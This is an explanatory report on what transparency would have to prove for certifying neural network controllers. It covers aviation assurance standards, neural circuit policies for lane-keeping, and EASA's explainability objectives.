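# Safety certification of neural network controllers: what transparency would have to prove

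## What certifiers ask of safety-critical software, and why trained networks fit badly

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose outputs are commands to a physical machine, such as a steering angle for a car or a rotor speed for a drone. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to later units. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

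Machines that carry passengers or work near the public often need certification, a formal finding by an authority or its delegate that a system meets stated safety requirements. Some researchers propose getting neural controllers certified by limiting them to a few dozen units, so that a person can examine every unit. Whether this would help depends on what certifiers look for, which civil aviation has documented in great detail.

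### From severity to assurance level

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the procedure for large aeroplanes. An applicant lists the aircraft's failure conditions, the harmful states that failures or errors could cause, and grades each by its effects. The grade determines how rare the condition must be and the assurance level, which is the rigour required of developers. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes these levels, which run from A for catastrophic conditions to E for those with no effect.

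| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
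| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur in the working life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft fly. For a type that logs 100 million hours in total, a probability of one in a billion per flight hour means 0.1 expected occurrences. Nobody demonstrates such a rate by flying and counting, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA also says that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore cannot let the aircraft depend on one controller, neural or otherwise.

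These rates suit parts that wear out, such as pumps and wires, because engineers can estimate how often they fail. A wrong line of code, by contrast, is there from the first flight and gives the wrong output every time the triggering input arrives. The FAA classes it as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure, and handles errors by other means. Developers traditionally found errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and the agency still accepts this for simple systems that perform few functions and have few links to the rest of the aircraft. In more complex systems, the possible states are too many to test or cannot all be listed, so the applicant may use development assurance instead. This is planned work meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

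The circular defines a system as complex when its operation, its failure modes or their effects are hard to understand without analytical methods. Anyone who argues that a twenty-unit network controller can be certified because a person can read it is in effect claiming that the network is not complex by this definition.

### Traceability and coverage

The engineering society SAE International covers development assurance for the aircraft and its systems as a whole in *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually cited as ARP4754B. The US regulator, the FAA, recognised the previous edition in *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011). The corresponding document for software is DO-178C, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts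 DO-178C as one way to comply, but not the only way, and expects applicants who use it to meet every objective for their software's level.

Much of DO-178C concerns a chain that runs from requirements to code. For a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, a high-level requirement might be to command two degrees of nosewheel steering towards the centreline for each metre of offset. Engineers refine it into low-level requirements (units, sign conventions, limits), a programmer turns those into a line of code, and a tester writes tests from the requirements. Traceability is the record of these links, which a reviewer can follow in either direction. Sometimes a designer has to add something that no higher requirement contains, which DO-178C calls a derived requirement. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, developers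 should record why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess safety. Code that traces to no requirement is called "extraneous code".

Tests written from requirements can show that software does what was required, but not that it does nothing else. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, addressed this. Code that isn't linked to any requirement might never run during these tests, and might contain a function that affects safety. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the requirements-based tests exercised, and account for any code that did not run. George Romanski, whose company Verocel does this work, similarly says in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for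 Airborne Equipment* that unexecuted code means either that the requirements are incomplete or that the software does something beyond them. He adds that testing has to stop somewhere, and that the industry agreed to use coverage to decide when.

How much of the code's structure the tests must exercise depends on the level. At levels A to C, every statement must run at least once. At A and B, every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, must also come out both true and false. Only level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", one test with only A true and another with both false would satisfy decision coverage, but those tests cannot distinguish "A or B" from plain "A". MC/DC requires a further test with only B true. For n inputs, MC/DC takes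 at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues give an exercise with a 36-input expression, for which trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years.

Coverage does not prove that code is correct, even for ordinary software. The same tutorial has a short program in which one test runs every statement and still passes if the programmer has typed "or" where "and" belongs, because the chosen inputs make both conditions true. The tutorial claims only that if tests confirm the intended functions, and coverage shows that all the code is reachable and adequately tested, the two together give more confidence that there are no unintended functions. Traceability and coverage are both meant to expose unintended behaviour, which is anything the system does that no requirement covers and that could affect safety. People hope to expose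 the same kind of behaviour by making neural networks transparent.

### A three-unit network with full coverage

Suppose an engineer hands the centreline task to a network, to work at offsets of up to 10 metres. Let x be the offset in metres and u the nosewheel angle in degrees, both positive to the right, so that the required command is u = −2x. The network has one input, three units and one output. Each unit passes on its sum when that is positive and gives zero otherwise. With weights invented for the purpose, the trained network computes

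u = −2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x) + 8·max(0, x − 5)

One unit responds to offsets on the right and one to offsets on the left, and between them they produce exactly −2x. The remaining unit wakes only beyond 5 metres to the right. Perhaps the training data held few examples out there, and nothing in training pushed its output weight of 8 down to zero. The program on the aircraft, which reads the weights w, b and v from a table, is short:

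```
u := 0;
for i in 1 .. 3 loop
   s := w(i) * x + b(i);
   if s > 0 then u := u + v(i) * s; end if;
end loop;
```

In a test at x = 3, the three sums are 3, −3 and −2. The "if" is true once and false twice, every statement runs, and because the decision contains a single condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC. The output is −6, as required. This one passing test achieves all the structural coverage described above for level A. A second test at x = −3 gives +6, which is also correct.

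At x = 7 the network outputs −14 + 16 = +2. The aircraft is seven metres right of the centreline, and this command steers it 2 degrees further right, when the required command is 14 degrees left. The command has the wrong sign at every offset beyond about 6.7 metres.

A programmer could have written the same faulty function by hand:

```
u := -2 * x;
if x > 5 then u := u + 8 * (x - 5); end if;
```

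This program and the network return the same number for every x. But the same two tests never execute the program's assignment after "then", so the coverage report lists it as unexecuted. An engineer looks for the requirement behind it, finds none, and removes it. In the network, the surplus behaviour comes from two table entries, the bias of −5 and the output weight of 8. The loop that reads them is correct, and the tests exercise it fully. Changing the 8 to 0 would repair the controller without changing any of its code.

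Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the general point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give a neural network 100 per cent coverage. Testers could instead count the units activated rather than the lines of code executed. That works in the example, where the far-right unit stayed at zero in both tests and activating it would have required an offset beyond 5 metres. But many networks use smooth functions in which units are hardly ever exactly at zero, so nearly every input activates all of them to some degree. Where units do switch on and off, the network's behaviour depends on which are on together. Twenty such units allow up to about a million on-off patterns, and a tester can see each unit active once while covering very few of those patterns.

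Another possible answer is to write requirements for the weights. DO-178C has a category that might fit, the parameter data item, which is a set of values that the software reads and that developers manage separately from the code. According to the FAA's guide, high-level requirements should describe how the software uses such data, its structure and, where applicable, the value of each element. So a developer could write "the output weight of the far-right unit shall be 8", and the trace would be formally complete. But it would be worthless, because a trace link exposes unintended behaviour only when a person can judge whether the lower item serves the higher one, and nobody could give a reason for the 8 except that training produced it.

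### The statement of concerns and the operational design domain

The standards bodies reached a similar diagnosis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and published in Europe as ER-022, is a "statement of concerns" in which a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee reviewed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that conventional checks are poor at predicting or detecting, and designers and users may be unable to interpret what the model does. The committee then took on drafting a new standard.

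Bezzecchi and colleagues mention explainability in their summary, but several of their concerns would remain even if people could understand every weight. One is the move from the training computer to the aircraft. Engineers train a network on powerful machines with software unsuited to flight, then convert it for a small onboard processor. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so examining the trained network is not enough to verify the version that flies.

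Since a network's behaviour comes from examples, developers also have to state where the examples apply. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work and its developers claim performance. For the three-unit controller, it might be offsets of up to 10 metres on either side, on dry pavement, at taxiing speed. The ODD sets the range that tests have to cover. Developers could exclude the faulty region from their claim by cutting the limit to 5 metres, but something else would then have to keep the aircraft within 5 metres or take over when it strays. Checking the boundary is trivial when the input is a single offset, but not when it is a camera image, because engineers describe the domain in terms of weather, light and surface, and no simple test on pixel values corresponds to "light rain".

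Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, the FAA has used "intended behavior" for a model's output inside its ODD and "unintended behavior" for its output outside. By that definition, the wrong turn at 7 metres, inside a 10-metre domain, is intended behaviour with a large error. The older sense of "unintended", the one behind structural coverage, is more useful for judging transparency because it includes the wrong turn wherever the developer draws the boundary.

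The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which go on adapting, and intends its initial approvals for learned systems. This report covers only learned controllers. Their training ends before certification, and they operate with the certified weights. A fixed network without memory, run on the same hardware and software, returns the same command for the same input every time, so randomness is not what makes it hard to certify. Some controllers are recurrent, meaning they carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Their commands depend on recent history as well as the present input, even though their weights do not change.

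### Three senses of transparency

People who call a network transparent may mean any of three properties, and a certifier would use each differently.

A network is inspectable if a person can examine its units and connections and say what each does. The centreline network is inspectable because a reader can see from its formula, without running a test, that one unit acts only beyond 5 metres to the right and that its weight of 8 outweighs the correct −2. The reader can then ask which requirement that unit serves, just as they would for an idle line of code.

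Explainability means giving people understandable information on how a model, or one of its outputs, came about. For example, a display might read "steering 6° left: aircraft 3 m right of centreline". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written objectives for explainability. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, requires the information to be understandable, reliable and relevant for the person receiving it, and to come in time and in suitable detail. Pilots need a different sort of explanation from engineers and auditors.

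A network is analysable if a tool can prove or refute statements about its behaviour, whether or not a person understands the network. For this network, a suitable tool would refute the statement "for every offset from 0 to 10 metres, the command is never to the right" by returning a counterexample, such as 7 metres. It would prove the same statement for offsets from 0 to 6 metres. This network can be checked by hand because its output is one straight line between 0 and 5 metres and another beyond 5 metres, but the same kind of question makes sense for a network that nobody could understand.

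A controller can have one of the three without the others. A tool may settle a question about a network whose units no one can interpret, and a person may be able to describe every unit of a recurrent controller but not work out what the units do together over a minute of driving. Explanations are the easiest to overrate as safety evidence, since they usually concern one output at a time. The cockpit message about the aircraft at 3 metres is accurate, but a pilot could read it on every flight without learning what the controller does at 7 metres.

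## The proposal: controllers small enough to examine unit by unit

The best-known attempt to build a neural controller that a person could inspect is the neural circuit policy (NCP), a network of at most a few dozen units. Its wiring is modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used an NCP with 19 units to keep a car in its lane.

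The idea grew out of work that borrowed more directly from biology. *C. elegans* backs away when something taps its dish, and biologists have mapped the circuit responsible. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) describes how researchers kept that circuit's wiring, replaced its biological settings with ones found by a search algorithm, and used the result to control robots. They expected a handful of neurons to be enough because each connection in their model applies its own nonlinear function, so a small network can produce complicated behaviour. The settings also correspond to physical quantities in a nerve cell, which should make the network's internal activity easier to interpret. The NCP follows the general plan of the worm's wiring without copying a particular circuit.

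### From camera image to steering command

The 19 units receive 32 numbers, called features, that a series of convolutional layers extracts from each camera frame. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter. The 19 units turn the features into a steering command through 253 connections, which the authors call synapses.

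The wiring runs in one direction through four layers. The sensory neurons pass on the features and are not counted among the 19. The next three layers contain 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and a single motor neuron that supplies the output (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024, *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*). The command neurons also connect to one another, which carries over information from earlier frames. If every unit received all 32 features and the outputs of all 19 units, there would be 19 × (32 + 19) = 969 connections, about four times as many as the NCP has.

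IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutes involved, describes how the team collected many hours of video of people driving around Boston and trained the convolutional layers and the 19 units together to reproduce the drivers' steering. An engineer designing a lane-keeping controller by hand would first define its inputs, such as the offset from the lane centre in metres. In an NCP, training determines what each of the 32 features represents at the same time as it sets the weights that use them.

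### The equation inside each unit

The units in the centreline example computed their outputs from the present input alone. An NCP is built from liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons, each of which holds a state that changes over time. Farsang and colleagues write the rule for the state x of unit i as a differential equation, in the form that neuroscientists use for the voltage across a cell's membrane:

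C · dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ · (eᵢ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ · S(aⱼᵢ·yⱼ + bⱼᵢ) · (eⱼᵢ − xᵢ)

On the left, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which the state changes, and a larger capacitance C slows that change. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the state back towards a resting value eᵢ with strength gᵢ. The sum adds the effect of every synapse from another unit or input j. The signal yⱼ passes through S, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the trained numbers a and b set how steeply and where it rises. In a nerve cell, S would be the probability that the synapse's channels are open. The synapse's strength when they are fully open is gⱼᵢ. The last factor determines the direction of the effect, because an open synapse pulls the state towards the synapse's target value eⱼᵢ, up if the state is below it and down if the state is above it.

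Suppose a unit has a capacitance of 1, a leak of strength 1 towards a resting value of 0, and one synapse of strength 4 with a target value of 1. While the synapse is closed, the unit drifts towards 0 with a time constant of one second, so it covers about 63 per cent of the distance in that time. When the synapse opens fully, the strengths add up to 5. The unit then settles at 4/5, the average of 0 and 1 weighted by the strengths, and its time constant drops to a fifth of a second. It therefore responds to a signal faster than it returns to rest after the signal ends. The word "liquid" refers to the way the time constant changes with the input.

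Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, proved two limits on such units. The time constant stays within a fixed range, which for the example runs from a fifth of a second to one second. The state stays within a range set by the target values, however large the inputs become. Both are useful to an engineer who fears that a recurrent controller might run away, as a badly tuned amplifier does. Neither says that the steering is right, since a command to turn hard left on a straight road is also within range. (Proofs about what such networks do on the road are a harder matter.)

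A computer has to advance the equation in steps. Hasani and colleagues found standard solvers unsuitable because they would need an enormous number of steps. They devised a rule that updates each state with one division, and they repeat it a fixed number of times per input. The number of repetitions affects the answer. In the example, if the synapse has just opened and the unit starts from 0, the exact state after a tenth of a second is 0.315. One step gives 0.267, and ten equal steps give 0.309. A developer who trained the network with ten steps and installed it with one would put a different controller in the vehicle, which is an instance of the conversion problem that Bezzecchi and colleagues raised.

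In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues called numerical solvers a bottleneck for this family of networks. Their alternative computes the state at a later time directly from a formula. According to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026), this reduces the computation to that of ordinary recurrent networks. The formula is an approximation, however, so if a developer adopts it, the equation above no longer describes the units exactly.

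### What the small number counts

Most of the controller lies outside the 19 units. IST Austria gives 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole system. The units' share can be estimated from the 2024 paper by Farsang and colleagues, which lists a 19-unit NCP with 444 synapses and 1,833 parameters. That total fits the equation exactly if each synapse has four trained numbers (g, a, b and e) and each unit has three. On the same basis, the 2020 controller, with 253 synapses, would have 1,069 parameters in its recurrent part, or about 1.4 per cent of the 75,000. The convolutional layers hold nearly all the rest.

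The 2024 network has the same 19 units as the 2020 network but more synapses, because it takes in more features. Its fully connected version has 1,577 connections, which is 19 × (19 + 64), so its convolutional layers must output 64 features, compared with 32 in 2020.

What is counted also affects comparisons with other networks. The 2020 team compared the NCP with a large convolutional network that produces the steering command itself, and with two networks in which 64 fully connected recurrent units follow the convolutional layers. One of these used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a standard type with gates that control what each unit retains. The other was a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), whose units also follow differential equations but with fixed time constants. The news site Synced reported, in *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives*, that the complete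 NCP system is 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, which would give the convolutional network about 4.7 million parameters.

Synced also reported that the NCP's recurrent part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's. These ratios are hard to reproduce. If the CT-RNN received the same 32 features, its 64 units would have 64 × (64 + 32) = 6,144 connections, 24 times the NCP's 253. An LSTM has four sets of connections where the CT-RNN has one, so its ratio would be 97. Both results are about a tenth of the published figures, so either a decimal point was misplaced or the ratios count something else. If the decimal point was misplaced, the NCP's control part is still much smaller than those of the other two networks, but by one or two orders of magnitude, not three.

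A certifier would have to assess the whole chain from pixels to steering, which is a network of 75,000 parameters with an unusually small last stage.

### Lane-keeping on the road

Lechner and colleagues tested the controllers in two ways. In the passive test, they gave the networks recordings from public roads and compared the networks' steering with the human driver's. They split the recordings into ten parts and rotated which part they held back from training. In the active test, the networks steered a real car around a private track while the researchers counted crashes. The researchers repeated this test with increasing amounts of random noise added to the camera image.

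Synced reported that the NCP's offline squared errors were comparable to those of the convolutional network, the LSTM and the CT-RNN, on both training and held-back data. This suggests that the task did not need more than the few connections in the NCP's control part. But a low offline error doesn't guarantee good driving, because the next image in a recording is the same whatever the network commands. On the road, a small steering error moves the car, so the camera may show a view that the human driver never produced, and errors can build up.

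The team's main claim was that the NCP resisted noise better than the other deep networks. Lechner said in the press release that disturbed images became an insurmountable problem for the others, and he called the NCP's strong resistance a direct consequence of its neuron model and architecture.

Two details of the procedure matter if these results are used as safety evidence. The private track had narrower roads than the public ones and no lane markings, and none of the networks, including the NCP, generalised well from one to the other. The researchers therefore trained separate versions for the track, on recordings of a person driving there. The road test thus covered a small ODD, and the controller that passed it was a different one from the controller that did well on public-road recordings. The researchers also chose the weights for the car by hand from several stages of training. They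 looked for a low error on data held back from training, but preferred an earlier stage when the errors were similar, because they expected it to generalise better. This is ordinary research practice, but a certification file would need to record the reasons for the choice.

### Separating the neuron from the wiring

In the 2020 comparison, the NCP differed from its rivals in the type of neuron, the wiring and the number of units, so better driving could have come from any of these. Farsang and colleagues set out to separate these factors. Four of the six people who wrote the original paper, Lechner, Hasani, Rus and Grosu, also co-wrote this one.

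They compared LTC neurons, whose connections they call chemical synapses, with CT-RNN neurons, whose connections they trace to electrical synapses. In an electrical synapse, the current depends on the difference between the two units' states, and no channel opens or closes. They tested each kind of neuron with NCP wiring and with full connections. All five networks took their input from convolutional layers of the same design and learned from recordings of human driving in summer and winter. The networks predicted the road's curvature, which a fixed formula converts into a steering angle for the particular car.

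The tests took place in VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from recorded drives, so each steering decision changes the next image. The researchers ran every network 125 times in each condition and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. In some runs they added noise of a kind absent from training. The parameter counts in the table exclude the convolutional layers.

| Neuron and wiring | Units | Connections | Parameters | Crashes without noise, summer / winter | With noise of variance 0.1 | With noise of variance 0.2 |
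|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring | 19 | 444 | 1,833 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 11% / 1% |
| LTC, fully connected | 19 | 1,577 | 6,365 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 18% / 2% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 19 | 444 | 482 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20% / 8% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 64 | 1,700 | 1,828 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5% / 3% |
| CT-RNN, fully connected | 64 | 8,192 | 8,320 | 0 / 2% | 9% / 6% | 68% / 25% |

The network in the last row, the CT-RNN design from the 2020 comparison, is the only one that crashed without added noise. A network with the same type of neuron but NCP wiring did not crash until the noise was at its strongest. So sparse, layered wiring accounts for much of the robustness that the team had earlier credited to the wiring and the new neuron together. Farsang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the architecture.

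The type of neuron also matters, but how much depends on whether the networks being compared have the same number of units or the same number of parameters. With 19 units and identical wiring, the LTC network crashed less often under heavy noise than the CT-RNN, 11 per cent against 20 per cent in summer, but it had almost four times as many trainable parameters. When Farsang and colleagues gave the CT-RNN about the same number of parameters, which took 64 units, it did better than the LTC network in summer and slightly worse in winter. It also had the lowest average error on held-back recordings, 0.163 against 0.173, though this difference was well within the spread between training runs. The stronger argument for the LTC neuron is that it achieves similar performance with only 19 units, so a person has fewer to examine. The table provides no evidence that having fewer units makes a controller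 more robust.

### Drones and other later tests

Makram Chahine, Hasani and colleagues tested liquid networks on a drone in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023). The networks learned from human demonstrations to fly the drone towards a target using its camera. The test was then to do this out of distribution, in surroundings that looked very different from those in the training data. The researchers reported that the liquid networks generalised better than the other types they compared. Good performance outside the training conditions is welcome to a certifier, but it cannot replace a stated ODD, because a drone that copes with three new landscapes may still fail in a fourth.

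Lane-keeping has become a common test for new recurrent designs. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) replaced the recurrent layer of existing lane-keeping models with its own module and compared it with alternatives in two simulators. One of these, CarRacing, reduces steering to a choice from a short list of actions. The disturbance test changed the colour and texture of the background but not the shape of the track. The paper reported that its own module was more robust and attributed this to an effect like that of a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. An LTC unit smooths its input in a similar way, because its state takes time to follow. Slow units should therefore have some resistance to flickering noise, whether or not anyone can say what each unit does.

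There is still little evidence from outside the original group of researchers. The EU grant that funded the synapse comparison also supported *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026), which continues the same line of research. None of these later studies repeats the 2020 drive in a real car.

### Four arguments for small controllers

The proposal to certify a small network depends on arguments separate from driving performance, though better driving would be a reason to use one. People often conflate these arguments, although they concern different parts of the controller and different senses of transparency.

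The claim of inspectability is that a person can describe the role of each unit. Hasani said in the press release that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this is impossible for larger models. Researchers plot a unit's state along the route on a map. If the state rises in every left-hand bend and falls in every right-hand one, they have a description of the unit's role. A person can read through nineteen such maps, but not a million. Later work has looked for ways to measure how interpretable a compact controller is, including *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues. If the descriptions are accurate, an assessor could trace each unit to a requirement. However, they cover only the last 1.4 per cent of the parameters, and they describe how units respond to features that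 have no agreed meaning.

A second argument is about attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence the output. Researchers display these in a saliency map, a copy of the image with the influential pixels highlighted. Hasani reported that the NCP focused on the curbside and the horizon, and said that this was unique among artificial intelligence systems. Farsang and colleagues later found that the 19-unit LTC network focused on the road surface and its edges in summer and on the edges alone in winter, while fully connected networks also drew on irrelevant parts of the scene. CT-RNNs with NCP wiring showed the same focus as the LTC network, so it isn't unique to liquid neurons.

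The saliency maps come from the convolutional layers, not from the 19 units. They are valuable because they are the only evidence in this debate about the larger part of the network. But the argument from them does not depend directly on the controller being small, since a researcher can compute the same kind of map for a network with millions of parameters. The maps also show only where the influential pixels are, not what the network computes from them.

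Embedded systems engineers have a third reason to like small networks. The computer in a steering unit or a small drone has little memory and power, and it must deliver each command before a deadline, since a late command can be as harmful as a wrong one. At four bytes each, 75,000 parameters take up 300 kilobytes, which fits on many microcontrollers. The convolutional network's 4.7 million parameters would need about 19 megabytes, which generally does not fit. The recurrent part also needs to store only 19 numbers from one frame to the next. IST Austria's press release mentions use in "relatively simple systems" as an advantage, and *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* counts Lechner and colleagues' work as part of a shift from large, accurate models towards compact ones for limited hardware.

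A controller's computing time is predictable if it performs the same operations for every input. Small size only makes the time limit easier to meet. Hasani and colleagues' solver is predictable because it takes a fixed number of steps. A solver with an adaptive step size would not be, even with 19 units. Large convolutional networks and LSTMs also perform a fixed sequence of operations, so their timing is predictable too, on a big enough processor. In the NCP, most of the computing time probably goes to the convolutional layers, because they apply each weight at many positions in the image. The time limit is a sound engineering reason to use small networks, but it has little to do with transparency, since a controller could meet it and still steer the wrong way.

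The broadest argument comes from outside robotics, in the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin criticised the practice of training a model that nobody understands and then building a second, simpler one to explain it. She argued that the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. People relying on the explanation will not know which inputs those are. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She held that a short list of rules often predicts as well as an opaque model when the data are a table of meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. She concluded that developers should look for an interpretable model first when the stakes are high.

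Rudin's reasoning supports the NCP's aim of making the controller itself understandable, but it applies less well to the system that Lechner and colleagues built. Her strongest cases start from inputs that already mean something to people, whereas this system takes in camera images, which are grids of brightness values. The convolutional layers that turn these images into features are a black box in her sense, and she criticized the use of saliency maps to explain black boxes. A controller with 19 units that took in speed, distance and heading from conventional sensors would fit her argument much better. Even then, her argument is about which kind of model to prefer and does not set out how much a person must understand before the model is safe to use.

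### What the authors claimed about auditing

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Lechner and colleagues claim better generalisation, interpretability and robustness than much larger black-box systems, and they limit the result to "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system", such as lane-keeping. The abstract does not mention certification, although readers could take the word "auditable" in the paper's title for a claim about it. IST Austria's press release and the summary of a talk by Grosu titled *Neural circuit policies* do not mention certification either.

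In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) uses "auditability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. He considers one model more interpretable than another if people can better comprehend its internal dynamics, its way of reaching decisions and its predictions. He acknowledges that no formal definition exists, and proposes to make the idea more rigorous by asking whether a model has desirable properties such as causality, fairness, robustness and trust. He wants interpretability for a reason close to the one behind development assurance, because nobody can test for every combination of risks in a system that learns the whole task.

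An auditor in a regulated industry compares a product or process with written criteria and records whether it meets them. Hasani's definition lets a researcher rank two networks, and may well place the NCP above an LSTM, but the definition has no pass mark. It also groups robustness with comprehension, although testers can measure robustness without understanding any unit. A developer who wanted to turn the 2020 result into a certification argument would have to take the criteria from elsewhere.

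## What regulators have written about transparency, and the first projects

EASA has come closest to writing such criteria. In March 2024 it published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 of a concept paper that tells companies, before binding rules exist, what the agency expects to ask of them. EASA describes this as a first set of usable objectives and warns that they are not definitive guidance. However, the agency can apply them to an individual certification project. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the coming rules, also names Issue 02 as the basis for those rules.

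### Which controllers the paper covers

EASA sorts systems by how much authority a person keeps. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select actions and carry them out by itself, but a person oversees it throughout and can override it. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and a person monitors it from a distance or plays no part. A neural controller carries out its own actions, so it is at least a Level 2 system. On a drone that nobody watches it would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover yet.

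Issue 02 deals mainly with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Lechner and colleagues trained their lane-keeping controller this way. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later issue. In that method, a controller practises in an environment and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

EASA's tightest limit is on assurance levels, which run from A to E. It will at first accept a supervised model only if the components that contain it need no more than level C. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience with its guidance, and because it cannot yet say how an applicant might meet some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, which works from examples without answers, the limit is level D. Developers also may not give such a component a lower level because an independent one backs it up, as they sometimes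 do in conventional systems.

None of these limits depends on the number of units. If a wrong steering command could lead to deaths, even a controller with 19 units would need level A or B, which is beyond what EASA accepts for now.

### Learning assurance before explanation

Much of the concept paper concerns learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model's data, training, generalisation and robustness. These activities follow a process drawn as a W. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W joins two Vs because developers verify the trained model, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify the converted version. The second verification deals with the conversion problem that Bezzecchi and colleagues raised.

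EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, because it considers explanations impractical for a model whose performance nobody has grounds to trust. The argument for neural circuit policies reverses this order, because understanding the units is supposed to give people a reason to trust the controller.

EASA's order, which puts assurance before inspection, has some merit, because a reader can understand the centreline network completely and it is still unfit to steer an aircraft. But the same reader would find the network's fault without running a test, so inspection can contribute to assurance. EASA allows for this when it says that explanation methods will also support the learning assurance objectives.

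EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly for complex models such as neural networks, but it does not say how much transparency would be enough. A separate part of the paper covers risk mitigation for applicants who cannot open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. EASA is evidently prepared to consider models that nobody fully understands, as long as applicants address the remaining risk in another way.

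### The nine explainability objectives

Nine objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover explanations for the people who develop, approve or investigate a system.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of these people or groups needs explained |
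| EXP-03 | Identify and document explanation methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or both |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate the level of confidence in the model's output |
| EXP-05 | Design it to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Design it to monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries |
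| EXP-07 | Design it to monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Add the results of these three kinds of monitoring to the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

Only the first three concern explanations in the ordinary sense. An applicant could meet the other six with a controller whose units nobody can interpret.

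EASA expects the list under EXP-01 to include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. They need to establish causal links between inputs and outputs, find the model's boundaries, and identify regions of the input space where it performs badly.

Separate objectives cover pilots and other end users, partly to build their trust. EASA cautions that explanations are only one influence on trust and that some, such as a warning of a malfunction, will not increase it. A certifier has even more reason to be cautious, because a pilot may trust a controller that is not trustworthy.

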